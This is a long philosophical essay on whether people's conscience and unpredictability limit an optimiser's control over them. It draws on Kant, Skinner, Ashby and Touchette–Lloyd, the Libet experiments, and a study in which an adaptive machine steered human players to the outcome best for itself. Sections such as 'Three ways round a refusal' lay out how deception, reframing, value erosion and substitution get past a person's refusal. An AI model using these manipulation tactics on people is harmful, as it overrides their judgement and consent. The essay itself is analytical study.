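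Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, goes further and defends particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. His main argument is that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes in private life, it may be a reason to do it as a protest. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is sweating from torturing people. Defenders of principles can add exceptions, so that a promise binds unless the promised act is immoral or somebody extracted the promise by threats. Dancy sees no obvious point at which the exceptions would stop.

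Suppose an optimiser scores acts by adding up points and deducts two for breaking the law. The score is wrong for the protest, where illegality counts in the act's favour, but adding two points instead would make it wrong for theft. If most morally relevant facts can count either for or against an act in this way, no fixed list of weights captures what conscience responds to, and an optimiser that searches hard for the highest score may well find an act that decent people would refuse to do.

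However, a fixed measure need not be a list of weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out the reply that reasons may vary with context in a regular way. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act when the moral law permits the act and counts for nothing otherwise, which is itself a rule. *Virtues and rules* also gives a reason to doubt that people could judge well without principles, which is that much good judgement consists of thoughts like "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency".

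A machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down rules, whether or not such rules exist. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland points out that social animals know what behaviour their group accepts, though they have no language for stating rules. It is also extremely hard to write instructions that would turn a reader into a skilled pianist. Churchland looks for a better account of moral knowledge in neural networks, which store what they learn in the strengths of many connections instead of in sentences. *Artificial Moral Cognition* presents an artificial moral agent, built partly from such networks, as an illustration of particularism. Particularism seemed to put conscience beyond the reach of machines, but it may describe fairly well how a trained machine works.

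Defenders of the view that conscience cannot be optimised can reply that a model may match someone's verdicts in a thousand cases and still go wrong in the next, as Wittgenstein's pupil does when continuing a number series, especially if the model lacks the background that people share. But the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue, in work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people could not judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations combined in regular ways. A model could presumably learn such regularities, but only testing can show how well. An optimiser needs only the verdicts, although whether the model would really be judging may depend on whether judgement requires consciousness.

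Even a perfect set of verdicts would not give the optimiser control. Suppose a company wants an official to sign a false safety certificate for a bridge. A complete model of her conscience would predict that she will refuse, but it would not make her sign. The company also doesn't need to measure her conscience, because it wants her signature and can easily check whether it has it. The claim about rules is a good reason not to replace people's moral judgement with a formula, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that conscience limits control. That limit depends on whether people keep refusing.

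### "I can do no other"

According to tradition, the religious reformer Martin Luther told an imperial assembly in 1521 that he stood by his writings and could do no other. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), calls this kind of inability volitional necessity. People in this condition are physically able to act otherwise, but they can't bring themselves to do so because of something they care about. Unlike an addict who hates the craving that defeats him, they have no wish to stop caring about it.

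Volitional necessity doesn't always come from conscience. In a later essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that giving up her child for adoption would be best, but then finds she can't do it. The argument from conscience instead needs people like Luther, whose inability follows from their judgement of what is right.

Susan Wolf's *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) argues that people who can't do otherwise may still be free, a reply to the worry that a conscience like Luther's is only one more mechanism. She observes that people say "he couldn't hurt a fly" as praise. She takes freedom to be the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone whose past leaves them unable to do this isn't free, but someone whose past makes them certain to do it has lost nothing worth having. Kant gives a similar example of a man who has set his heart on some pleasure and will pay almost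 anything for it, but gives it up without hesitation when he finds that it would mean neglecting his sick father. Kant thinks the man proves his freedom by being unable to resist duty.

Wolf's defence covers only people whose moral judgement is sound. A fanatic may be just as unable to give way, and would be just as hard for an optimiser to influence. Any limit conscience places on control depends on how firm the conscience is, and a firm conscience can be badly mistaken.

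A firm conscience also makes people easier to predict, as with a pharmacist who never sells opioids without a prescription. McDowell says that others can rely on a kind person to behave kindly when the situation calls for it. Someone with a torn conscience is harder to predict and probably also easier to influence.

Kant saw no conflict between being predictable and being free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he holds that the past completely determines a wrongful act, considered as an event in time, but that the person, considered as a being outside time that gives laws to itself, could still have left it undone. He also writes that anyone with complete insight into a man's mind could calculate his conduct as surely as an eclipse, and that the man would still be free. Many philosophers find the idea of a self outside time obscure, but Frankfurt and Wolf reach a similar conclusion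 without it. The argument from conscience therefore can't rest on unpredictability, and the people who provide the best evidence for it are among the easiest to predict.

### Refusing and charging more

McDowell uses courage to explain absolute refusal. Two soldiers might both stay at a dangerous post. One weighs the danger against the duty to stay and finds the duty weightier. The other also values staying alive, but doesn't treat the danger, here and now, as any reason to leave. In McDowell's terms, for this second soldier the duty silences the danger instead of outweighing it. An optimiser could make the first soldier leave by strengthening the reasons to go until they outweigh the duty, but this would not work on the second, because a silenced reason counts for nothing however strong it is. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends this idea and argues that it does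 not need the support of Kant's theory of pure reason.

The argument from conscience can then take a more careful form:

1. Some people see some acts as so wrong that no reward to themselves counts as a reason to do them.
2. Offering a larger reward works only by giving people more reason to act.
3. Therefore, as long as those people see those acts that way, no reward will get them to do them.

This version would hold even if a model could predict moral judgement perfectly. It doesn't establish how many people have such a conscience, or how well it holds up when somebody pays them, gives them orders or lets them delegate. Experiments are needed to answer those questions.

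Suppose the false certificate for the bridge is worth £1 million to the company. The company offers an official £1,000 and keeps doubling the offer until the official signs or the next offer would exceed £1 million.

| Lowest price the official accepts | Result | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | Signs at the seventh offer, £64,000 | £936,000 |
| £400,000 | Signs at the tenth offer, £512,000 | £488,000 |
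| None | Turns down all ten offers | £0 |

All three officials turn down the first six offers, so nobody could tell at that point which of them would refuse any amount. Kant similarly thought that experience could never prove that anyone had acted from duty alone, because some hidden self-interest might have moved them. Turning down £512,000 shows only that an official's price, if there is one, is higher than that. The saying that everyone has a price is therefore as hard to prove as it is to refute.

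An official with a price of £3 million would also turn down all ten offers, so the company would do no better than with an official who would refuse any sum. But if the certificate were worth £5 million, the company would go on doubling its offer to £4,096,000, and only the official with the £3 million price would sign.

Treating a fixed refusal as an infinite loss leads to absurd results. An official who assigned an infinite loss to approving an unsafe bridge would have to refuse every certificate, because any certificate could be mistaken and even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. A conscientious official instead refuses to sign a certificate that she believes is false. Her refusal therefore depends on her beliefs, which the company may be able to change.

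### Three ways round a refusal

An optimiser can still achieve its objective by changing what the person thinks the act is, changing their values, or getting someone or something else to do it.

The company could forge the test results for the bridge, and the official would then sign with a clear conscience and without being paid. Kant says that a man who remembers doing wrong can't silence the accuser within him by calling it an oversight. The deceived official has nothing to accuse herself of because, unlike that man, she didn't know she was doing wrong.

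The company doesn't even have to lie. McDowell notes that a skilful description can bring someone to see a case differently, and that what people do depends on which fact stands out for them. A manager could truthfully emphasise the villages that will stay cut off until the bridge opens. Honest persuasion works the same way, so it is hard to say where manipulation begins. The company could also threaten to dismiss 40 workers unless the official signs. Her concern for them would then give her a moral reason to sign, which the argument above doesn't cover because it deals only with rewards to herself.

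Changing someone's values is slower. McDowell describes moral teaching as a few examples, with some talk about them, that change what pupils notice. An employer could use the same method to make officials notice less. Kant thought people do some of this to themselves when they argue with strict duties to make the duties fit their wishes, and when they allow themselves an exception just this once. Someone like Luther would resist an open attempt to change what he cares about, but a gradual change might never give him a clear occasion to resist.

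Philosophers disagree about whether values acquired in this way are the person's own. For Frankfurt, this depends on whether people now stand behind their desires, however they acquired them. If he is right, an optimiser could manufacture real moral assent, contrary to the original argument from conscience. In a 1987 paper, Wolf describes JoJo, who was raised by a dictator to share the dictator's cruel values. JoJo stands fully behind what he does, but Wolf argues that he isn't responsible for it, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. On her view, an optimiser that did this to someone would have damaged their conscience rather than gained their moral assent. The difference matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but in either case the optimiser achieves its objective.

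The company could also ask a different official. Suppose that nine officials in ten would refuse any bribe, that the tenth would sign for a sum the company can afford, and that the company can approach 20 officials without being reported. If each official's decision is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of the 20 will sign is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if the law requires the signatures of three particular officials, the chance that all three can be bribed is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. How far conscience limits control therefore depends partly on how many people have to agree. If the regulator accepts certificates issued by software, the company may not need an official.

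## The case that steering does not need prediction

A company can offer bribes to 20 officials until one accepts, without knowing in advance which one will. Critics of the argument from unpredictability think most control works like this. They reject the argument's first premise, that controlling what people do requires predicting it, so they can accept everything Scriven and Popper claim about the limits of forecasting.

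### Skinner and the arrangement of consequences

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who experimented on animals and people, wanted to turn the control of behaviour into a technology. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, argues that people's surroundings govern what they do, largely through the consequences that follow their acts. If a hungry animal gets food after doing something, it becomes more likely to do it again when it is hungry. Skinner calls the food a reinforcer. A trainer who wants a pigeon to turn left doesn't have to foresee the turn, and can wait until the trainer notices one and then feed the pigeon.

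People tend to run away from or attack those who control them by threats. Rewards provoke less resistance, so Skinner expects controllers to turn to rewards instead. Heavy taxes may drive people abroad or lead voters to remove the government at the next election. A state lottery can raise the same money, and only opponents of gambling, who seldom play, object to it.

Skinner quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau's advice in *Emile* that a teacher should let a child believe he is in control while the teacher arranges everything around him. Rousseau also wants the teacher to foresee every step the child takes and every word he speaks. Skinner's own method needs much less foresight, because a teacher who controls the rewards can let the child do something unexpected and then decide whether to reward it.

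The linguist Noam Chomsky thought there was almost no science in any of this. Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, argues that Skinner's thesis is false if "reinforce" has its laboratory meaning and empty if it doesn't. In the laboratory, a reinforcer strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Skinner hoped his book would persuade readers to give behavioural technologists more power. But reading the book isn't a consequence of giving them power, so it can't reinforce that behaviour. If "reinforce" only means that readers enjoy the book or learn from it, the theory adds nothing to ordinary speech. Chomsky also argues that if persuading people only meant pointing to pleasant consequences, an argument would work equally well with its steps in random order.

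He also doubts that science must eventually make people predictable. Even an intelligence like the one Laplace imagined, with full details of someone's genes and history, might predict very little of what that person will do.

These objections seriously weaken Skinner's claim that a science of reinforcement explains all behaviour, but they do much less to weaken the claim that steering does not need prediction. Chomsky insists that persuasion can change what people do, sometimes very effectively, and suggests that a doctor's argument might move a smoker as much as any reward. In another of his examples, a description of a napalm raid leads a listener to commit an act of sabotage that the speaker never mentioned. The speaker has influenced the listener, but this counts as steering only if sabotage was the aim.

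Skinner's position survives only as the modest claim that changing the consequences of an act changes how often people do it, whether or not anyone can explain why. Chomsky would call this trivial, since nobody needs a science to know that people are more likely to go to the beach in hot weather. But it is enough for a shop or a government that wants to change how often people overall do something.

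Skinner's account is weakest on conscience. He holds that people want something if they act to get it when the occasion arises. Chomsky points out that, on this definition, nobody could want something but hold back out of conscience. The definition implies that an official who refuses a company's money to sign a false certificate doesn't want the money, even if the official would love to have it.

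### Three ways to manage without a forecast

The trainer with the pigeon is using feedback. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, described a very simple form of feedback in *The Black Box*, a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagines an experimenter who moves the levers on a sealed box, writes down what its dials do, and looks for regularities. Children learn to open doors this way, by working the handle and watching the latch without seeing the mechanism in between. Ashby adds that an experimenter who knows nothing about the box may as well begin by moving the levers at random.

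Feedback requires a situation that recurs. Ashby notes that some states of a black box never return, whatever the experimenter does, and gives the example of investigating a new type of enemy mine and setting it off. Offering a bribe to an honest official can be similar. If she reports it, the company learns how she responds but can't use that knowledge.

A controller can also work with averages. When the same lever setting produces different readings on different occasions, Ashby suggests studying long stretches of the record, because the averages may be regular even if the single steps are not. Suppose 5 per cent of people respond to one message and 6 per cent to another, and a political party doesn't know which message is better. If it sends each to 10,000 people, the better message will get about 100 more responses on average, and will lead about 999 times in 1,000. If it sends each to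 only 100 people, the better message will get one more response on average, and will lead only slightly more than half the time.

The other way to steer people without predicting them is to narrow their options. A council can use bollards to keep cars out of a street without knowing which drivers would have turned in. Milder measures leave every option open but make some more attractive. In the 1930s the US government paid farmers to grow less, because the constitution did not allow it to compel them. As Skinner recounts, the Supreme Court first held that a power to give or withhold unlimited benefits is a power to coerce, and later ruled that equating temptation with coercion would cause endless legal difficulties. Whether or not the payments were coercive, the government could set them without forecasting what any one farmer would decide.

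### Ashby's law

Ashby is best known for a law that might seem to rule out control of this kind. It concerns a regulator, such as a thermostat or a teacher, that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances keep upsetting it. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome. K is the variety that the surroundings absorb before the regulator acts. In the simplest case, variety is the number of possibilities expressed in bits, so two possibilities make one bit, four make two, and eight make three.

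Suppose ferry passengers have eight reasons for wanting to go to the car deck during a crossing. A steward has two replies, and each reply has a different result for each reason. The reasons have 3 bits of variety and the replies have 1, so at least 2 bits remain, and the steward can't reduce the results to fewer than four. Reducing them to one would take eight replies. But if the door to the car deck is locked, all eight reasons lead to the same result without any reply from the steward.

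Principia Cybernetica rejects the version of the law without K, often quoted as the slogan that only variety can destroy variety, because variety can also fall without any matching response. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. If the slogan were true, it would strongly support the argument from unpredictability, because an algorithm with a limited repertoire could never match the endless ways in which people differ.

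### How much a controller has to know

Ashby's law counts the responses a controller has. A later theorem also takes account of what the controller knows. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the controlled system before the controller acts, and C is the controller's action. ΔH is the entropy, or uncertainty, that the controller removes. ΔH(blind) is the most it could remove without information about the state, even from the most favourable starting conditions. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how closely the controller fits its actions to the state. Each bit of that information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

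Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treat a controller that observes the system as a collection of blind controllers, which act without observing. Across all the occasions on which it chooses a particular action, the observing controller does exactly what a blind controller that always chose that action would do, so it removes at most as much uncertainty as a blind controller can. Knowing which action the controller chose reduces uncertainty about the original state by I(X;C) bits on average. The total reduction therefore can't exceed the most a blind controller can achieve plus I(X;C).

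Suppose a visitor stands in a corridor with four doors, each leading to a different room, and is equally likely to choose any of them. The uncertainty about which room the visitor will enter is 2 bits. A controller wants the visitor to enter the blue room.

In the first case, the controller can only relabel the options, by changing which room lies behind which door. If it has no information about the visitor, relabeling achieves nothing, because the visitor still has one chance in four of reaching each room. If it can predict whether the visitor will choose from the two doors on the left or the two on the right, which is one bit of information, it can put the blue and green rooms behind that pair. The visitor then has an equal chance of reaching either room, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. To get the visitor into the blue room every time, the controller has to predict exactly which door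 the visitor will choose.

A controller that can lock three of the doors does not need this information. If it leaves only the door to the blue room unlocked, any visitor who goes through a door must enter the blue room.

| What the controller can do | What it knows about the visitor | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the rooms | Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Rearrange the rooms | Left pair or right pair | 1 | 1 |
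| Rearrange the rooms | The exact door | 2 | 0 |
| Lock two doors and rearrange the rooms | Which of the two open doors | 2 | 0 |
| Lock three doors | Nothing | 2 | 0 |

Rearranging the rooms sends visitors with different intentions to different places, while locking doors sends them to the same place. Touchette and Lloyd call these one-to-one and many-to-one transitions, and a blind controller needs the many-to-one kind to remove any uncertainty. In the corridor, each bit of power over the doors reduces what the controller needs to know about the visitor by one bit. Power over people's surroundings can therefore substitute for knowledge of the people, so a prison governor can manage with less insight into inmates than a salesman needs into customers.

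Closing off options works well for preventing acts but is much less reliable for producing them. The visitor could also stay in the corridor, even with every door locked, and many acts of conscience require only that kind of inaction. However many alternatives the company closes off, the bridge official can leave the certificate unsigned on her desk.

The theorem also covers only one kind of control. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite. That is true of holding a machine to a narrow range of states but not of steering in the wider sense, because the shopkeeper who moved the chocolate sold more of it while making each customer's choice slightly less certain.

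The theorem also does not guarantee that information will be useful. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks one of 32 strings of five binary digits and a player guesses it. A correct guess changes the string to all zeros, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. A player who sees none of the digits can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty. A player who sees the first four digits and guesses the fifth removes 2.17 bits. An observer who knew only the results could infer that this second player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player had 4.

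### From less uncertainty to a chosen goal

A controller that makes the visitor's destination certain still fails if the visitor goes to the wrong room. *Proof Explained* therefore leaves open whether a similar bound holds for expected utility, the average value of the results to the controller. The obvious way to translate the bound gives a true inequality, but it implies nothing about how much a successful controller must know. This is because Touchette and Lloyd let the blind controller start from the most favourable conditions. In a game of guessing a password, it may assume that the password is "swordfish" and type "swordfish", so no amount of information could improve its result.

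A 2026 extension of the theorem avoids the problem. It represents the goal as desired probabilities for the possible results, and measures how far the actual probabilities are from them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. The blind controller must now face the same starting conditions as the informed one. To get closer to the goal than any blind controller could, a controller must still have mutual information with the state, though the new bound includes a correction term.

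The difference shows up when someone has to go out on a day with a 50% chance of rain, and success means taking an umbrella if it is raining and leaving it behind if it is dry. A person who always stays at home gets the same result every day, which removes all uncertainty about the result without checking the weather. The original theorem therefore can't show that anyone who succeeds must know something about the weather. Staying at home never achieves the goal. People who go out without checking are right half the time, and to be right 99% of the time they need at least 0.92 of the 1 bit of information about whether it is raining.

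This slightly narrows the case for steering without prediction. A controller needs no information about people when one action leads all of them to the result it wants, as with the single unlocked door. If different people need different treatment, and the controller can't change that, it has to find out who needs what.

### A machine that chose how a game ended

A controller can find this out by trial and error, even with a single person. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people in each. Each participant used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both the participant's action and a machine's action, which the participant couldn't see. The machine was programmed to reduce a different quantity, an aim that was not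 directly opposed to the participant's.

In the first experiment, the machine continually adjusted its action to improve its own result, and the researchers varied only how fast it adjusted. At the slowest speed, play settled near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its action alone. At the fastest speed, it settled near the outcome that game theory predicts when the human moves first and the machine responds, which was better for the human.

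In the second experiment, the machine estimated how each participant responded to it and chose its best reply to that estimate. The participants adapted in turn, which left them better off than before and the machine worse off.

The machine in the third experiment followed a rule that tied its own action to the participant's, without estimating the participant's responses. It tried two slightly different versions of the rule, compared its results under each, and moved towards the one that had worked better for it. After several rounds, the participants' typical actions had shifted to the point that was best for the machine, leaving the participants worse off. They were still responding sensibly to the bar they saw, but the machine's rule had changed which response was sensible.

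In a simplified version, suppose a participant's bar disappears when the participant's number and the machine's number add up to 6, and the machine is programmed to steer the participant to 2. If the machine always copies the participant's number, the participant soon settles on 3. If the machine plays 1.1 times the participant's number, the participant settles on about 2.86. Because that is closer to 2, the machine raises the multiplier again, and it continues until the participant settles on 2, which happens when the multiplier is 2 and the machine plays 4. The machine needs no information about the total the participant is aiming for.

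A defender of the argument from unpredictability could say that the machine was still predicting, since its method depended on what had worked in the last pair of trials working in the next. The objection is fair, because feedback fails if people's responses change faster than the controller can learn them. But the method only requires people to respond tomorrow roughly as they did today, which is a much easier condition to meet than having to foresee what they will do.

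The experimental conditions also favoured the machine. The researchers gave the participants their goal, each action was a single number, and nobody had a moral reason to refuse. Chasnov and colleagues note that a participant who reasoned about the machine's rules could have reduced its advantage. The machine could then have taken that reasoning into account, and so on without end, like the race between Scriven's predictor and chooser. They saw no such race, possibly because people and machines both have limited computing power.

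### Plans that do not depend on chaos

Readers who commented on Heninger and Johnson's essay disputed the argument that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate. They said a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable details. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, but builders put up roofs that keep out whatever rain comes. Sometimes a planner can even suppress the chaos. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but a rapid vibration will hold it upright without anyone having to calculate the path it would otherwise have taken.

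The chaos argument also risks ruling out human planning, since people make plans even though they cannot predict chaotic systems. Nobody has come close to showing that chaos would stop a far more capable planner, which would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth using and that no plan could avoid the remaining chaos.

One commenter objected that no agent can control more than it can predict. This is partly right, since in the corridor example a controller that locks three doors can predict which room the visitor will enter. But it can predict this because it locked the doors, and it still does not know which door the visitor would have chosen if all of them had been open.

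A better objection based on chaos is that the controller may have to keep intervening. If every action available to it leaves the system chaotic, and uncertainty about the system doubles every second, Touchette and Lloyd's calculation implies that the controller must gather at least one bit of information per second to stop the uncertainty from growing. Another commenter concluded that if a manipulator has to keep correcting for chaos in someone's mind, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear the influence. If human minds are chaotic in the relevant way, feedback can replace long-range prediction only while the controller remains in contact with the person.

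### One person, one act, one moment

Suppose the company needs one particular official to sign the certificate by Friday. It can't replace her, change the law or stop her from leaving the certificate unsigned. It expects her to report it if its first approach fails, so it has only one attempt and can't learn from feedback. Averages don't help either, because the company needs this one official's signature. It therefore has to know in advance what would get her to sign.

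Suppose such officials come in four equally common types. One type gives way to money, another to flattery, another to threats, and another to an appeal on behalf of the villages waiting for the bridge. An approach that works on one type fails with the others. If the company knows nothing about the official, its first approach has a one in four chance of working. One bit of information, narrowing her down to two types, raises that to one in two, and two bits make success certain. But if she would let four approaches pass without reporting them, the company could try each in turn and be sure to succeed without knowing her type.

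Real people fall into more than four types, and some would refuse every approach. A real company would need to know much more about them, and its information might be out of date within days. These limits on forecasting therefore matter to an intelligence officer trying to recruit one foreign scientist. They mostly don't matter to an election campaign, which can lose any particular voter and still win, or to an online shop, which can try again the next day.

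## Whether the nature of consciousness changes the answer

The company that wants a false safety certificate needs to know what would make a particular official sign it. Some people think it could never know this, or that knowing wouldn't help, because she is conscious and nobody can calculate or direct a conscious mind. Researchers disagree about what consciousness is, so the best way to test this idea is to take each of the main accounts and ask what would follow if it were true. Would her behaviour be unpredictable? Would it be impossible to steer? Would her conscience affect what she does, so that she refuses partly because she judges the certificate to be false?

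### Consciousness as something the brain does

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries usually cause and that usually makes people wince and pull away. Anything with a state that did the same job, including a computer, would be in pain too. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, applies this approach to consciousness. Many specialised processes in the brain run at once, mostly unconsciously, and compete to put information into a shared workspace with little room. The workspace broadcasts the information that gets in to the other processes, which lets the person remember it, talk about it and act on it. On this theory, being conscious of something is having it broadcast in this way.

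Neither view makes people unpredictable, since a broadcast has causes like anything else in the brain, and neither makes them impossible to steer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), a leading functionalist, describes a thought experiment in which engineers move a remote-controlled drone's controls on board, one by one, until nothing but the drone itself controls it. The drone then has a real kind of autonomy, but it still responds to its sensors, so someone could bring it down by putting a false landing light in front of its camera. Similarly, the company can't broadcast anything in the official's brain, but it can compete for her attention by talking constantly about the villages that need the bridge.

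On both views, conscience affects what people do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explains this kind of influence using control variables, which are things whose changes lead to systematic changes in an outcome. The official's belief that the test results are false is a control variable for her signature, because if the belief changed, she would probably sign. No single neuron is a control variable for her signature. However, any control variable for her is also one for the company if the company can change it, which is why forged test results can get round her conscience.

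One objection is that if the firing of the official's neurons is enough to stop her from signing, her judgement seems to play no causal role. Functionalists usually reply that the judgement is what the neurons are doing, so it doesn't compete with them. *Circular causality in volition* proposes instead that mental and neural processes influence each other. *How causal is “circular causality”?* distinguishes a stone breaking a window and thereby disrupting the bonds between the glass's molecules, which is not mysterious, from a whole acting on its own parts, which is much harder to understand. The official's refusal needs only the ordinary kind of causation, in which her judgement affects what her hand does next.

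Predictive processing is a theory of the whole brain that some researchers extend to consciousness. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises the predictions according to how reliable it estimates each source to be. Suppose someone expects a parcel to weigh 10 kilograms and the signals from their muscles suggest 14. If the brain gives both figures equal weight, the parcel feels like 12 kilograms. If it gives the expectation three times as much weight, the parcel feels like 11. The brain can also remove a mismatch by acting to make the world fit the expectation.

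A supporter of this theory might describe the official's conscience as a very confident expectation that she doesn't sign false certificates, which she fulfils by refusing. Her conscience would then help cause her refusal and make her easier to predict. This description also suggests how someone could wear her down. Each small exception she made would count as evidence against the expectation, and an employer who controlled most of what she saw at work would supply much of the evidence.

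### A decision as a cause in its own right

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts from what experience is like rather than from what the brain does. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, roughly the extent to which a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do if someone divided the system into separate pieces. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, use the theory to argue that people's decisions cause their acts and their neurons don't:

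1. To exist physically is to be able to affect things and to be affected by them.
2. Something exists in its own right only if it has this power over itself, as a whole that nobody can reduce to separate parts. A conscious experience does.
3. Where such wholes overlap, only the most integrated one exists in its own right. In the relevant part of a waking brain this is the experience, so the neurons there don't also exist in their own right.
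4. Only what exists in its own right can cause anything.
5. Therefore a person's decision causes the act, and the neurons don't.

If this is right, conscience has as much causal power as anyone could want. But Tononi and colleagues don't think this makes people unpredictable. They imagine someone choosing which charities to support while a computer simulates the person's neurons, and they expect the computer's predictions to be almost perfect over a few seconds in a controlled setting. They write that "genuine free will is fully compatible with full predictability", because someone with strong reasons for a choice should make it again in the same circumstances.

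If integrated information theory is true, a computer with no experience at all could predict the official's refusal. Tononi and colleagues describe a system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The two behave identically, but only the four gates form an integrated whole, which the theory requires for consciousness.

The theory also allows that a person can be steered. Tononi and colleagues hold that a free choice requires a person to see alternatives, weigh reasons, decide and then carry out the decision. Someone who does as they are told without considering anything else does not meet the first condition. Thorough indoctrination can make a person choose almost by reflex, without weighing reasons, and a strong magnetic field aimed at the right neurons could replace the decision. In these cases the person has lost some freedom but still does what whoever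 is steering them intended.

The theory is also highly controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience. Its argument about free will depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which many philosophers would reject. Tononi and colleagues expect a good model of the neurons to predict the same acts whether the neurons or the decision causes them, so accepting these premises would make little difference to a controller.

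### If experience causes nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes conscious experience but experience causes nothing. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine produces but which doesn't help move it. *Experience and Autonomy* addresses the worry behind this view, arguing that neuroscience strongly suggests brain processes alone are enough to control behaviour. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* explains the feeling of freedom as a mistake about what caused an act, but concedes that this explanation fails if conscious intentions have causal power.

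If epiphenomenalism is true, the guilt the official feels at the thought of signing has no effect. But provided that her judgement is a process in the brain, it still distinguishes true certificates from false ones and stops her from signing the false ones. She therefore refuses exactly as often as before, and the company gains no new way to make her sign. Epiphenomenalism also has the awkward implication that pain never causes anyone to say they are in pain.

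### What the brain does before a decision

Experiments on the timing of decisions are the best-known evidence that conscious will comes too late to matter. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flick a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot move round a clock face. The participants then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about half a second before the movement. The reported urge came about a fifth of a second before the movement.

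Libet did not think he had disproved free will. He thought people could still veto the movement and joked that he had found "free won't", according to *Free Will vs. the Totalitarian Temptation* (2026), an article in Science and Culture Today, a website that argues for design in nature. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points to a gap in the experiment. Libet didn't establish how often the readiness potential appeared without any movement, so it was unclear how well it predicted movement.

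In 2008, Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press. Four seconds or more before the press, their predictions were right about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. That lead time is striking, but the predictions carried little information. If both buttons are equally likely and errors are equally common for each, a prediction that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 of the 1 bit needed to know the choice.

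Aaronson once wrote a simple program that did better without a scanner. People typed G and H in any order they liked, and the program used patterns in what they had already typed to guess the next letter. It was right about 70% of the time, which amounts to about 0.12 bits of information per letter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Soon and colleagues left long gaps between choices and took other steps to rule out patterns of this kind. But Aaronson is right that beating chance is a weak test, and he asks whether a scanner can predict better than his grandmother could.

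In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of Libet's result. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and if nothing else determines when people move, they may do so when this activity crosses a threshold. Researchers who line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them will then find a steady climb, even if nobody had decided to move when the climb began.

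A game with a fair coin shows how this can happen. A player adds one for heads, subtracts one for tails, and stops on first reaching 5. The last toss always takes the total from 4 to 5. The toss before it always takes the total from 3 to 4, because a total of 5 would already have ended the game. If many games are lined up by their last toss and averaged, the average total climbs towards the end, though each toss was fair. Someone who sees a total of 3 during a game can't tell that the end is two tosses away, because the chance of two heads in a row is only one in four.

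A 2019 experiment by Uri Maoz and colleagues is more relevant to the official, because flicking a finger has nothing to do with conscience. Participants chose between pairs of charities. In some rounds their choice affected which charity would receive a large donation, and in others both charities would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was largely absent when the choice affected the donation.

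Science and Culture Today treats this as support for free will. The finding does suggest that Libet's result can't simply be extended to decisions people care about, but the absence of one signal doesn't mean that the brain was doing nothing, and other signals may build up before a considered choice. The Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης*, describes a study comparing free choices, such as picking a doughnut over a tart, with forced ones, such as buying a tart when only tarts are left. Brain activity built up towards both in a strikingly similar way. The choices that mattered in the charity experiment were also no less predictable, since they matched the participants' earlier ratings of the charities more closely than the choices that made no difference did.

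### A mind outside the brain

Interactionist dualists believe that the mind is not physical and that it acts on the brain. Science and Culture Today supports this view with the work of Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who stimulated the brains of awake patients. The patients could always tell whether Penfield had made a limb move or they had moved it themselves. After more than 1,100 operations, he had not found the will anywhere in the brain, and he concluded that it belonged to an immaterial mind.

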